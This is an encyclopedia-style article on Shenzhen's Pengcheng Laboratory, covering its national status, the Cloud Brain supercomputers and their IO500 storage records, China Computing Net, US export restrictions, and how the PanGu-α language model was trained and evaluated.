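# Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen: its Cloud Brain supercomputers and large language models

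## What Pengcheng Laboratory is and its place in China's national laboratory system

Pengcheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室, also written Peng Cheng Laboratory or PCL) is a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, the technology centre of Guangdong province in southern China. It is named after a nickname for the city. The laboratory works on communication networks, network security and artificial intelligence. Abroad, it is known mostly for its Cloud Brain supercomputers and the large language models it has trained on them, PanGu-α in 2021 and the PengCheng-Mind series from 2023. It builds the supercomputers with the telecoms company Huawei, using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

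The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Its founding director, Gao Wen, a computer scientist and professor at Peking University, still held the post in 2026, according to Informa Tech's *Wen Gao*, a speaker's biography. Gao is also a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a deputy to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. China Daily's *Gao Wen* (2023) lists two posts closer to the laboratory's work, as chair of AITISA, an alliance of AI companies and research bodies, and as head of the working group that writes China's standards for compressing audio and video.

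AI is only part of the laboratory's programme. 鹏城实验室's *Faculty Position*, an undated recruitment text apparently from before 2023, lists network communications, cyberspace and "network intelligence" as the main fields, and advertises posts in the theory behind 6G mobile networks. Peking University (2026) announced a February 2026 *Nature* paper on joining fibre and wireless links at very high bandwidth, whose first author is a doctoral student shared by the university and the laboratory. Liu Yunjie, a network engineer then at the laboratory, worked on a national test network for future internet designs, which Hetao Online's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021) describes as the only major basic science project in its field. For security research, the laboratory has a cyber range, a closed simulation of computer networks in which teams practise attack and defence. In applied science,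 the Pengcheng Nebula system, which Newsgd covered when it was announced, is meant to bring AI to astronomy and remote sensing.

### Provincial origin and national rank

China has had state key laboratories since 1984. Most are units inside a university, research institute or company, which supplies their staff and space. A national laboratory is larger and more independent, with its own legal identity and a mission that the central leadership has approved. The Science and Technology Progress Law, revised in 2021, reserves national laboratories for fields that affect national security and the development of the whole country, and puts them at the head of the system, with key laboratories in support.

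Central approval, rather than legal independence, distinguishes national laboratories from provincial ones. Guangdong founded ten provincial laboratories, and South China University of Technology's *Guangdong Artificial Intelligence and Digital Economy Laboratory (Guangzhou)* (2025) describes one of them as an independent legal entity. MERICS and Pengcheng Laboratory both call Pengcheng a "new-type research institution". The term refers to an institute run with mixed funding and freer rules on hiring and pay than older state institutes have, and it can apply to a laboratory of either rank.

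Pengcheng Laboratory started at the provincial level. SmithGroup's *Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shibilong Park Phase I*, an architects' project page, lists it as the first of four planned provincial laboratories, and one of its official aliases in US records is "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology". The evidence for national rank is less direct. In its recruitment text, the laboratory claims approval from the central authorities and a place in the country's "national strategic scientific and technological strength". That phrase fits a national laboratory but doesn't prove that Pengcheng is one, because Xi Jinping also applied it in 2021 to research universities and leading technology companies. MERICS discusses Pengcheng as a participant in the national laboratory system but cites no decision or date. It is safest to describe Pengcheng as a laboratory founded at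 the provincial level that later won central approval and now does national work. None of these sources makes clear exactly when it moved up.

The laboratory promises recruits stable and sufficient research funds but gives no sum, and MERICS has no budget figure either. The recruitment text gives a partial staff count of 31 academicians and more than 200 other senior researchers, including both full-time staff and people who also hold a post elsewhere. MERICS's figure of about 410 is also partial, since it covers only scientists in fields that China designates as frontier and strategic.

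### What each partner puts in and gets out

The central government approves the machines, gives them official standing and provides research projects. Gao's slides in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* list Cloud Brain II among the major scientific facilities of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning ministry. In return, the state gets a large AI computer built on Chinese chips. It evidently values the result, since Cloud Brain won a first prize in the State Science and Technology Progress Award in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖*).

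Shenzhen's contribution is the most visible because much of it is land and buildings. The city and the laboratory jointly ran the tender for the first phase of a new campus, with about 436,500 square metres of space, according to Archello's *10 Design appointed to lead on the design of Shenzhen Pengcheng Laboratory*. The recruitment text gives the full site as 2,039 mu, or roughly 136 hectares, and recruits can also expect help with housing and school places. In return, the city wants computing for Shenzhen's own AI applications and a stronger position in research for the surrounding region, both of which Gao's slides list under "local demand".

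Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported that Huawei and the laboratory jointly developed Cloud Brain II on Huawei's Atlas 900 system, which combines the company's Kunpeng general-purpose processors with its Ascend chips. The project lets Huawei show that its chips work at scale, and MERICS credits Cloud Brain with helping both Huawei and the search company Baidu train language models. Huawei also benefits, less obviously, from software adapted to its chips, because researchers have little use for a new chip that can't run their existing models. Gao reports that three organised rounds of adaptation produced more than 70 models for MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training AI models, and that these made up over 60% of the converted models in MindSpore's public library. The laboratory has therefore used public money and volunteers to do a good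 part of the work that makes Ascend usable.

University professors hold second appointments at the laboratory, and twelve mainland universities, including Peking and Tsinghua, train doctoral students jointly with it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology signed a similar agreement in 2023 (Chai, 2023, *HKUST, Pengcheng Laboratory join hands for PhD programs*). In return, the universities get doctoral places, joint publications and time on a machine that few of them could afford.

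### The basic computing terms

Chinese reports give computing capacity in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS, or "P"). One PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations a second, and a thousand PFLOPS make an exaFLOPS (EFLOPS). The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. AI training uses 16 bits (FP16) or fewer, while the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers uses 64 (FP64), at which the same machine runs much more slowly. An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training a model. By Gao's figures, for example, one Ascend 910 reaches 256 trillion operations a second at FP16 and 512 trillion on whole numbers. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training; PanGu-α has 200 billion. A token is the unit of text, a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and predicts.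 Tokens are now also used to measure demand. China's models processed more than 500 trillion a day by the end of June 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势*.

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing at FP16 at the end of September 2026, according to Wang, Liu and Zhang (2026) in *大咖说丨刘文强：中国算力发展的十大趋势*. The target for Cloud Brain II in 2020 was 1,000 PFLOPS, or one EFLOPS, which was very large for a machine at the time but is about 0.04% of that national total.

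### China Computing Net

Most of the country's capacity is therefore elsewhere, in centres that cities, companies and telecoms operators built separately and with different equipment. China Computing Net (C²NET) is the laboratory's project to link such centres so that users can draw on them as one resource. According to *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025), by November 2025 it had linked computing nodes in more than 20 cities and, with support from Cloud Brain II, served tens of thousands of researchers.

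The central government has a wider programme with the same aim, called the national integrated computing power network. It grew out of a 2022 policy of moving data centres to western provinces, where electricity is cheap. The laboratory calls its own project 中国算力网, and Chinese sources also use that name for the national network, so the two are easy to confuse.

Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) describes how jobs move through two centres on the national network. Each centre tells a dispatch platform what chips it has and how much capacity is idle. A user, such as a company with an urgent model to train, submits a job to the platform. Staff or software then match it to a centre with suitable chips, the data travel there over a fast line, and the results come back the same way. An executive at the centre in Zhengzhou said that this scheduling had raised use of the network's resources from under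 50% to full load. He works for the company that runs the centre, so the figure deserves some caution, but the logic is sound enough, since idle machines in one province can take the overflow from another.

Sending data over long distances causes delay and can cause data loss. Huanqiu reports that the delay between the eight national computing hubs is now no more than about 20 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a job that runs for hours in one place. Networks send data in small packets, and when some go missing, the sender has to resend them and slow down. Liu Yunjie, by 2026 chief scientist at a different laboratory, wrote in an article reprinted in Guancha's *院士发文：破解我国算力困局，应建设“算力高铁”* (2026) that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of packets halves transmission efficiency, and above 1% almost nothing useful gets through.

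This matters most when one training run is split between distant centres, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and all of them wait for the slowest. Liu cites a test in which training across 2,000 kilometres kept 98% of the efficiency of a single site. That is impressive if it holds for ordinary users on ordinary lines, but the figure depends on special high-quality links, and Liu is arguing for a national network of them. The test also covered the national technology and did not measure the performance of the laboratory's own network.

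Gao described the national effort's progress on July 18, 2026, at a Shanghai forum that the laboratory helped organise, according to China Daily's *Computing power highlighted as new-generation infrastructure in AI era* (2026). The fullest account of the speech, a machine-translated item on the investment platform Webull, describes three stages. In the first, about 70% complete, the centres join a single database that shows their operating status in real time and goes to the National Data Administration, the government's data agency. In the second, which Gao expected to take about five years, selected groups of users run jobs jointly across centres while the network stays closed to the public. The third, which may take ten or twenty years, opens the network to everyone once billing and management work. An automatically generated bulletin, DoNews' *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径*, gives the same stages.

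A stronger source for the 70% is Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), which reports that the national monitoring and distribution platform connects to about 70% of the country's AI computing resources. It also quotes Gao's aim that "using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity." But a centre's connection to the platform does not guarantee that outside users can use it, and the 70% does not measure how much computing moves between regions. The remaining obstacles are partly commercial. Wang and colleagues report that Liu Wenqiang, of a government research institute for the electronics industry, called for common interfaces and metering standards, and for rules on settling payments between regions, all of which electricity grids have long had.

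### Standards and data protection

The laboratory's documented work on the safe use of AI is mostly about data. Gao's slides describe a scheme in which a hospital or a city office places its records on a trusted platform and outside developers send their programs there. The developers test on sample data, and then the program runs on the full set in a sealed environment. Only results such as a model's parameters may leave, and a reviewer checks them first. Gao also lists weak points, including the chance that someone hides private data inside an approved result.

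The laboratory's researchers also help write technical standards, and MERICS calls the laboratory an important voice in Chinese AI governance, giving brain-computer interfaces as its example. Neither Gao's slides nor the MERICS profile mentions a programme to study whether an AI system will pursue the goals its developers intend.

### US restrictions and the question of military links

On January 6, 2025, the US Commerce Department added the laboratory to its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending the laboratory anything subject to US export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

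The bureau gave its reasons for Pengcheng Laboratory and six other Chinese entities together. It accused them of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation, and of ties to "activities of concern" that include hypersonic weapons and software for modelling weapons damage. Three of the others have names that identify them as optics institutes or companies, and one is another Guangdong provincial laboratory. The rule shows that the US government regards Pengcheng Laboratory as part of a military supply problem, but it does not establish that the laboratory works on hypersonic weapons, because the bureau did not specify which entity did what.

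MERICS makes a more specific claim, that the People's Liberation Army "is believed" to practise offensive operations at the laboratory's cyber range. Fang Binxing, who led the design of China's internet censorship system, is behind the range's creation and has publicly urged China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable and harder to detect. His views make the claim more plausible, but they are not evidence that it is true, and the MERICS profile offers no direct proof. Neither the profile nor the US rule includes a response from the laboratory.

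The listing also complicates foreign collaboration. MERICS counts 556 AI papers that researchers with ties to the laboratory wrote with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022. The listing probably has a smaller effect on the laboratory's computing, because Cloud Brain II had already been running on Huawei's processors for years by then.

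## The Cloud Brain computers: chips, speed and storage rankings

Pengcheng Laboratory has built two AI computers and is completing a third. Cloud Brain I came first, but most published details are about its successors. The laboratory and Huawei launched phase 1 of Cloud Brain II in November 2019. It offered 100 PFLOPS, and they planned to reach 1,000 within a year, according to SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. The larger machine moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district on September 15, 2020, and started trial operation in October.

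Cloud Brain II has 512 nodes, which are in effect large servers. Each node has four Kunpeng processors, two terabytes of memory, six solid-state drives and two fast network ports, according to *MADFS* (Wang Runji, 2021), a set of slides by a Tsinghua University student who worked on the machine's storage. The Kunpeng chips run the operating system and supply data, and the Ascend 910 chips do the multiplication. Huawei's Atlas 900 design combines three kinds of fast link to speed up the exchange of results between chips during training. Huawei says this cuts the delay at each exchange by 10 to 70%.

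### How 4,096 chips make 1,000 PFLOPS

Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020) puts the number of Ascend chips at 4,096. With Gao's FP16 figure for each chip, the total is

4,096 × 256 trillion ≈ 1,049,000 trillion operations a second, or about 1,049 PFLOPS.

Huawei's catalogue figures give nearly the same total. Huawei's *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)* lists one cluster at 256 to 1,024 PFLOPS at FP16, depending on its size. Shenzhen Daily reported that the laboratory would install four clusters, and four of the smallest would total 1,024 PFLOPS. The 2,048 Kunpeng processors add only about 1 PFLOPS of general computing.

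These speeds are theoretical. They assume that every chip multiplies on every clock tick and never waits for data, which doesn't happen in real training. Huawei published one measured result for the Atlas 900, which trained the image classifier ResNet in 59.8 seconds, ten seconds faster than the previous record. But ResNet is far smaller than a large language model, and a one-minute run can't show how well the chips work together over weeks.

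Huawei designed the Ascend 910, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require foreign factories to get a licence if they used American technology to make chips designed by Huawei. TSMC stopped deliveries in mid-September, the same week that Cloud Brain II moved into its building, so the laboratory seems to have got its chips shortly before the cutoff. For later versions of the Ascend, Huawei turned to SMIC, the largest chip manufacturer in mainland China.

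### Cloud Brain III

Cloud Brain III is meant to be sixteen times as fast as its predecessor. Yicai's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), a news item relaying an announcement from Shenzhen's city government, gives a planned capacity of 16,000 PFLOPS. It also describes the machine as the only Shenzhen project on the 14th five-year plan's (2021–2025) list of major national science infrastructure, a category that includes telescopes and particle accelerators.

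By October 2026 most of the machine was working. 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026) reported from a conference in Shenzhen that 10,000 PFLOPS of capacity had entered trial operation while construction continued, and that the machine would become a core node of China Computing Net. The number is plausible given the plan, but the sourcing is thinner than for Cloud Brain II, because 睿思网 is a small site that covers infrastructure and property, and its item is two paragraphs long.

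Neither outlet names the chip or the precision behind these figures. 睿思网 describes the computing power as domestic and the design as a "supernode", in which very fast links join many chips so that software can treat them as one large server. The chips are presumably Ascends, given the laboratory's partnership with Huawei, but their generation is undisclosed. The precision matters more because it changes the implied size of the machine. At FP16, 16,000 PFLOPS would equal 62,500 of the first Ascend 910 chips, but at 8-bit precision, which that chip handles twice as fast, it would equal only half as many. FP16 is the better guess, because the laboratory used it for Cloud Brain II and China's national statistics also use it. If so, the 10,000 PFLOPS in trial operation are about 0.4% of the country's AI computing power.

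Chinese computing centres have a reason to withhold such details. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a conference report by a supercomputing specialist who works for a vendor in the field, describes a talk in which James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University matched Chinese entries in the TOP500 with institutions that the US government later put on its Entity List. Pengcheng Laboratory has been on that list since 2025, so it may now have less to lose by publishing such details.

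The national prize of July 2026 was almost certainly for work that preceded Cloud Brain III, which was still three months from trial operation. Chen names the winner only as "Pengcheng Cloud Brain", which could mean any of the three machines or the whole series, but Cloud Brain II and its software are the most likely basis for the award.

### What the IO500 score measures

Cloud Brain's best-known results are in the IO500, a twice-yearly ranking of how fast computer systems store and retrieve data. The IO500 doesn't measure calculating speed, so a system without AI chips can win. Shenzhen Daily nevertheless reported in 2020 that the partners took the test to prove the machine's "world-class advanced computing power".

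The score combines two quantities:

score = √(bandwidth × metadata rate)

Bandwidth is the amount of data the system reads or writes each second, in gibibytes (GiB, slightly more than a billion bytes). Metadata is information about files, such as their names, sizes and locations. The metadata rate is the number of operations, in thousands, that the system completes each second when it creates, looks up, reads or deletes small files.

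Each quantity is a geometric average over several tests. The runs in Wang's slides have four tests for bandwidth and eight for metadata, so the average is the fourth or eighth root of the results multiplied together. The tests come in easy and hard versions. The easy bandwidth tests move data in pieces of 4.7 megabytes, and the hard ones in pieces a hundredth of that size. The hard metadata tests put all the files in one folder, about 3.5 billion of them in a large run.

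For Cloud Brain III, Huawei (2026) reports a bandwidth of 8,291.11 GiB a second and a metadata rate of 43,903,983.64 thousand operations a second in June 2026. The score is then

√(8,291.11 × 43,903,983.64) ≈ 603,335,

which matches the published 603,334.58 apart from rounding.

The two halves count equally in the formula, since doubling either one raises the score by 41%. In practice metadata decides the ranking because it has much more room to grow, which is why Lockwood calls the IO500 "essentially a metadata performance leaderboard". Drives and cables limit bandwidth, while better software can speed up metadata operations many times over on the same hardware. For example, one of the eight metadata tests is a search through all the files, and Wang says the standard search program could scan a single folder with only one process, however large the machine. Wang's team calculated that a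 search 100 times as fast would raise the whole score by at least 30%, even if the system moved data no faster. The search is one-eighth of one half of the score, so the score would be multiplied by the sixteenth root of 100, or about 1.33.

### The wins of Cloud Brain II

Cloud Brain II entered the IO500 ranking in November 2020 and came first on the full list with a score of 7,043.99. It also won the ten-node challenge, which limits the number of machines making requests, with 1,129.75. It used the MadFS file system, the software that organises stored data. Tsinghua University's *Computing storage system developed by Tsinghua researchers tops IO500 World Ranking* credits a group of professors and graduate students there, who ran the test with the laboratory and Huawei.

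MadFS is a "burst buffer", a fast temporary layer for data that a job is using. According to Wang's slides, the team started with GekkoFS, an existing research system, but couldn't get it to run on Cloud Brain II and wrote its own. MadFS spreads files over the drives inside the computing nodes. It saves time by intercepting a program's file requests before they reach the operating system. A formula turns each file's name and folder path into a number, which determines which node holds the file's record. Because no central directory has to handle every request, adding nodes adds capacity. MadFS also cuts each file's contents into chunks and spreads them over the nodes in the same way.

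Wang acknowledges that this speed involves tradeoffs. MadFS stores each record under its full path, so one lookup finds a file, but renaming means moving data. The design also gives up some consistency, so programs that have the same file open at once may get different sizes for it. These choices are reasonable for a temporary storage layer but poor for a permanent archive.

The 2020 comparison was also uneven. Blocks and Files, a storage news site, reported that Cloud Brain II used 255 client nodes, the machines that make requests, while the second-place Intel system had 52 clients and 30 servers and scored 1,792.98. The ten-node challenge is fairer, but it limits only the number of clients. In 2021, Wang's team used ten clients and another 50 nodes as servers.

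In 2021 Cloud Brain II's score rose to 36,850, and the machine also won the ten-node list again. *Supercomputer armed with Huawei AI system wins two global championships* (Global Times, 2021) reports that the score was nearly 20 times the runner-up's. Most of the gain came from less than two weeks of tuning. The team fixed a memory leak, used more of the machine, and changed how MadFS handles "sync" commands, which programs use to ensure their data is safely on disk before they continue. The sync change alone raised the score from 17,435 to 25,333. The final run used all 512 nodes, each as both client and server.

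Other Chinese systems then caught up on the ten-node test. Huawei took second place that November with its own OceanStor Pacific storage (Huawei, 2021). In June 2022 a system at the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan scored 3,534.42 and pushed Cloud Brain II into second place, according to CGTN (2022). That must have been the ten-node list, since Cloud Brain II already had ten times that score on the full list. By May 2023 Jinan's Cheeloo-1 led the ten-node research list with more than 130,000 points, according to China Daily's *NSCCJN boasts high computing performance* (2023). The winning ten-node score had grown more than a hundredfold in two and a half years, far faster than drives or networks improve.

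Cloud Brain II kept its lead among whole systems. A newer Tsinghua file system, SuperFS, raised its score above 210,000 in May 2023, more than 70,000 ahead of second place, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua’s Storage Research Group takes honors on World Top 500 List* (2023). Huawei puts Cloud Brain III's 2026 score at 2.8 times the previous record. That ratio is consistent with Cloud Brain II's 2023 score, so the laboratory apparently broke its own record.

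### The 2026 record and the production list

Cloud Brain III uses Huawei's OceanStor A800, a commercial storage product, whereas its predecessor relied on university software. In an ordinary storage server, data arrives at the network card and is held in main memory until the central processor sends it to a drive. When hundreds of machines write at once, the processor and memory become a bottleneck. In Huawei's design, the processor still determines where a file goes, but the data travels straight to the drive from a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor.

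Science and Technology Daily's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026) gives this design a throughput of 500 gigabytes a second per enclosure and more than 100 terabytes a second for the whole system. The bandwidth in the IO500 test was 8,291 GiB (about 8.9 terabytes) a second, less than a tenth of the whole-system figure. Both figures can be correct, because the IO500 figure averages results from easy and hard tests, and Huawei used 664 computing nodes, each of which would have had to move 150 gigabytes a second to reach 100 terabytes. But the larger figure is a stated capacity, which the IO500 result doesn't confirm.

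The metadata test ran nearly 44 billion operations a second across 79,680 processes, which left each process less than two microseconds per operation. A solid-state drive usually takes longer than that to respond, so many of the operations were probably handled in memory or in large batches. Huawei credits a multi-level cache and software with speeding up small files. These are legitimate techniques, but the result doesn't show that the drives themselves respond that fast.

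Cloud Brain III led the full list and the research list. The IO500's organisers had proposed separate research and production lists in 2022 to distinguish working systems from experimental set-ups (IO500, 2022). Lockwood writes that some Chinese research entries were "so absurdly gamed" that the committee had to split the ranking. He doesn't name Cloud Brain II, though MadFS was the kind of specialised system that the split was meant to set apart.

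Another Chinese company, Sugon, which makes servers and supercomputers, took first place on both production lists in June 2026 with its ParaStor F9000 storage (Sugon, 2026). Those lists accept only systems in real use that have enough redundancy that a broken part doesn't cause data loss. Lockwood reports that ParaStor had more than twice the bandwidth and metadata rate of the previous leader, at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, with fewer servers and about half the drives. He is wary of Sugon's result too, and suspects that the company compromised reliability to get its metadata speed. Cloud Brain III hadn't yet started trial operation, so it belonged on the research list.

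First place on any of these lists matters less for AI than it seems. Engineers can plan the order in which training reads its data, and Lockwood, who has worked on large AI machines, knows of no step that needs huge numbers of small, unpredictable requests. The one person he met at the conference who could explain the demand blamed inexperienced users with badly written programs. The case for fast metadata is stronger on a shared machine. Lockwood also heard that AI agents create so many files that they can easily crash ordinary file systems. Cloud Brain III will serve many research groups, so it may well benefit from fast metadata, but its score is weak evidence of how well it trains models.

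### Other large Chinese machines

Yicai also relays the claim that Cloud Brain III, once complete, will be China's largest single "major science facility" supporting research on neural networks with trillions of parameters. The claim compares it with other such facilities, not with every AI computer in the country.

Sugon's 8000 system, in Zhengzhou, is the obvious rival. It has 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards and went into service on July 9, 2026, as a core node of the national supercomputing network. Zhao (2026), in *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号*, reported that it was running at full load within a week. 凤凰网科技's strongly promotional *从WAIC“镇馆之宝”，看国产算力“全精度十万卡时代”* (2026) adds that the cards handle everything from FP64 to 8-bit integers and that a second system of the same size is in development. Neither article gives a total speed, and cards differ a great deal, so the two machines can't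 be ranked exactly. But even at FP16, Cloud Brain III would need only 62,500 of Huawei's 2019 chips to reach its full capacity, and fewer of any faster model, so Sugon's machine very probably has more chips.

Shenzhen has two other systems that are easy to confuse with Cloud Brain III. One is a 14,000-PFLOPS Ascend cluster from March 2026. The other is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which ranked first in the TOP500 in June and November 2026 (TOP500, 2026). LineShine uses only general-purpose processors and is built for scientific simulation. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) cited experts who thought its rank showed more about China's self-sufficiency in computing than about its position in AI.

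LineShine also shows why precision matters when comparing speeds. TOP500 lists its measured speed at FP64 as 2,198 PFLOPS, about a seventh of the 16,000 planned for Cloud Brain III. Dongarra (2026), a technical report on LineShine, puts its theoretical peak at FP16 at about 11,000 PFLOPS. If Cloud Brain III's figures are also for FP16, the part now in trial operation has slightly less peak speed than LineShine, which wasn't designed for AI.

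## How PanGu-α was trained and what it could do

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It could take on many tasks given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. But outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's service, and about 93% of the words in its training text were English. PanGu-α was a Chinese answer to it. In *PanGu-α* (April 2021), Zeng, Ren and colleagues presented three models with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters. Chinese sources usually round the largest to 200 billion. It was, to the team's knowledge, the biggest Chinese language model yet.

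Accounts differ about whose project it was. Pengcheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* says the laboratory led a joint team whose other main members were Peking University and Huawei's MindSpore developers and Noah's Ark research lab. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) lists the laboratory among the developers but also refers to "Huawei's PanGu team". The technical report's author list suggests a fairly even partnership. Of the four joint first authors, later papers place Wei Zeng and Hui Wang at the laboratory and Xiaozhe Ren and Teng Su at Huawei. The laboratory provided Cloud Brain II, and Huawei provided the chips, MindSpore and the job-scheduling software. The report doesn't make clear who designed the model or prepared the data.

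### A Transformer with a query layer

PanGu-α is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It reads a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next one. In training, the team adjusted the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given all the tokens before it.

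A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part lets every position draw information from earlier ones. It computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each earlier position, and takes the most information from the positions whose keys best match the query. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately.

An ordinary model of this kind predicts the next token from the top layer's output at the last token. PanGu-α adds a "query layer" on top, whose query is a vector representing the next position in the sequence. After 50 tokens, for example, this layer uses the vector for position 51 to find information in the text that helps predict the token there. Such a layer could in principle let a model predict words in any order, and Gao calls PanGu-α the first "random sequential" model in slides about it. But the technical report gives the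 usual left-to-right formula, and Zeng and colleagues report no test of the model without the query layer, so the layer's value is hard to judge.

The model's dimensions confirm its size. In each layer, attention uses four square tables of numbers, each with width² parameters, and the feed-forward part uses two tables that are four times as large. That makes 12 × width² per layer. The largest model has 64 layers and a width of 16,384, so

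12 × 64 × 16,384² ≈ 206 billion.

The table that turns the 40,000 vocabulary entries into vectors adds about 0.7 billion, which brings the total close to the reported 207.0 billion.

### From 80 terabytes of text to 1.1

The team collected nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 715 GB of the final corpus, and e-books supplied 299 GB. The other 85 GB came from news, encyclopedias and existing research datasets. The news articles date from 1992 to 2011, so the model's information about later events came mostly from web pages.

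Those pages needed the most cleaning. The team threw out any page with less than 60% Chinese characters, fewer than 150 characters or only a title. It also removed navigation bars, repeated paragraphs and pages with advertising keywords, and converted traditional characters to simplified ones.

The team then applied three filters. For the first, it compiled a list of 724 sensitive words and dropped every document that contained more than three of them. Zeng and colleagues explain that harmful or sensitive content would mislead the model, but they don't publish the list, so outsiders can't tell how much political material it removed. A spam classifier trained on 10,000 hand-picked junk documents caught advertising that the keywords had missed. A quality classifier like the one used for GPT-3 then scored each document, and the team discarded those with low scores.

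The last step was to remove near-duplicates, since the same article often appears in several places. Standard software took more than eight hours to check less than 200 MB. The team wrote its own version, which processed 500 GB in three and a half hours.

To choose cleaning rules and thresholds, the team had people read samples and trained a small model of 350 million parameters on 30 GB of the cleaned text. The team kept a new set of rules if it made that model better at predicting a separate set of high-quality text. This test is sensible because it measures how well the data train a model, although it favours text similar to what the team had already judged to be good.

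### Splitting the model over 2,048 chips

The largest PanGu-α model takes about 750 GB to store, while an AI chip of the time had 30 to 40 GB of memory. Training takes several times more memory. For every parameter, the chips must also hold a gradient, which indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the model's errors, and the records of the optimizer, the procedure that makes the change. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a report on a later Huawei model, puts the total at 16 TB for a trillion parameters, or 16 bytes each. At that rate, PanGu-α needed about 3.3 TB, which would fill the memory of more than 100 chips before any computation began.

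Zeng and colleagues combined five methods to spread the load:

- Data parallelism gives several groups of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. The groups combine their gradients before each update, so the copies stay identical. This saves time but no memory.
- Operator parallelism cuts the tables inside each layer into slices. Each chip multiplies its own slice, and the chips then put the partial results together. They have to do this within every layer, which takes very fast links.
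- Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Data move between chips only where one stage ends and the next begins.
- Optimizer parallelism removes a waste that data parallelism creates. Each copy of the model would otherwise keep identical optimizer records, so the copies divide the records among themselves.
- Recomputation, or rematerialization, discards intermediate results and calculates them again when the gradients require them. It costs extra computing but frees memory.

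For the largest model, the team divided the 64 layers into 16 stages of four and cut each layer's tables into eight slices. One copy of the model therefore took up 128 chips, and 16 copies trained side by side:

16 stages × 8 slices × 16 data groups = 2,048 chips.

This layout suits the machine's network, which is fastest inside a server, slower between servers in the same rack and slowest between racks. A Cloud Brain II server has eight Ascend chips, so the eight slices of a layer fit inside one server. The 16 stages occupy servers in one rack, and only the separate copies are in different racks. The copies can exchange some gradients while the chips are still calculating others, so the slow links delay the work less.

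Optimizer parallelism saved a good deal of memory. Each chip holds about 1.6 billion parameters of a copy of the model, which at 16 bytes each would take 26 GB of the Ascend 910's 32 GB. By Ren and colleagues' accounting, the optimizer uses 12 of those 16 bytes. Splitting the optimizer's share among 16 copies cuts the total to less than 8 GB per chip, which leaves room for the intermediate results.

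The version of MindSpore that trained PanGu-α only partly automated parallelism, although the laboratory's introduction calls MindSpore the first framework with "fully automatic parallelism". Developers wrote the model as if for one chip, then added notes on how to split each table and which stage each layer belonged to. The software worked out and inserted the necessary communication between chips, which saved a lot of difficult programming. But people still chose the layout, and Zeng and colleagues list an automatic search for the best one as future work.

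### Perplexity and few-shot scores

Zeng and colleagues first measured perplexity on web text held back from training. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next token: a value of 15 means that it is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The formula is

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct token).

The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 19.33, the 13-billion model 17.69 and the 207-billion model 15.59. Lower is better, so scores improved with size. But some of the largest model's advantage probably comes from training on text similar to the test text, which came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl made up 63% of the largest model's training mix but only 10% of the mix for the two smaller models, which were trained on a separate 100 GB selection.

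The main benchmarks covered only the two smaller models. The team compared the 2.6-billion-parameter version with CPM, a Chinese model of the same size that Zhang, Han and colleagues had developed at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and described in *CPM*. The comparison used 16 tasks, each tested with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one (one-shot) and with several (few-shot). For some tasks the model wrote its own answer. For multiple-choice tasks, the team inserted each option into a sentence and counted the option that gave the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

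PanGu-α won 11 of the 16 tasks zero-shot and 12 one-shot. Zeng and colleagues claim 14 wins in the few-shot version, but their own results show 13, which is also the count on Gao's slides. These are some of the few-shot scores, in percent:

| Task | CPM 2.6B | PanGu-α 2.6B | PanGu-α 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (CMRC2018, word overlap with the right answer) | 14.6 | 23.2 | 29.2 |
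| Factual questions from memory (WebQA, exact answers) | 13.1 | 23.7 | 31.2 |
| Choosing the right idiom from ten (CHID) | 66.8 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Choosing a news topic from four (TNEWS) | 70.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
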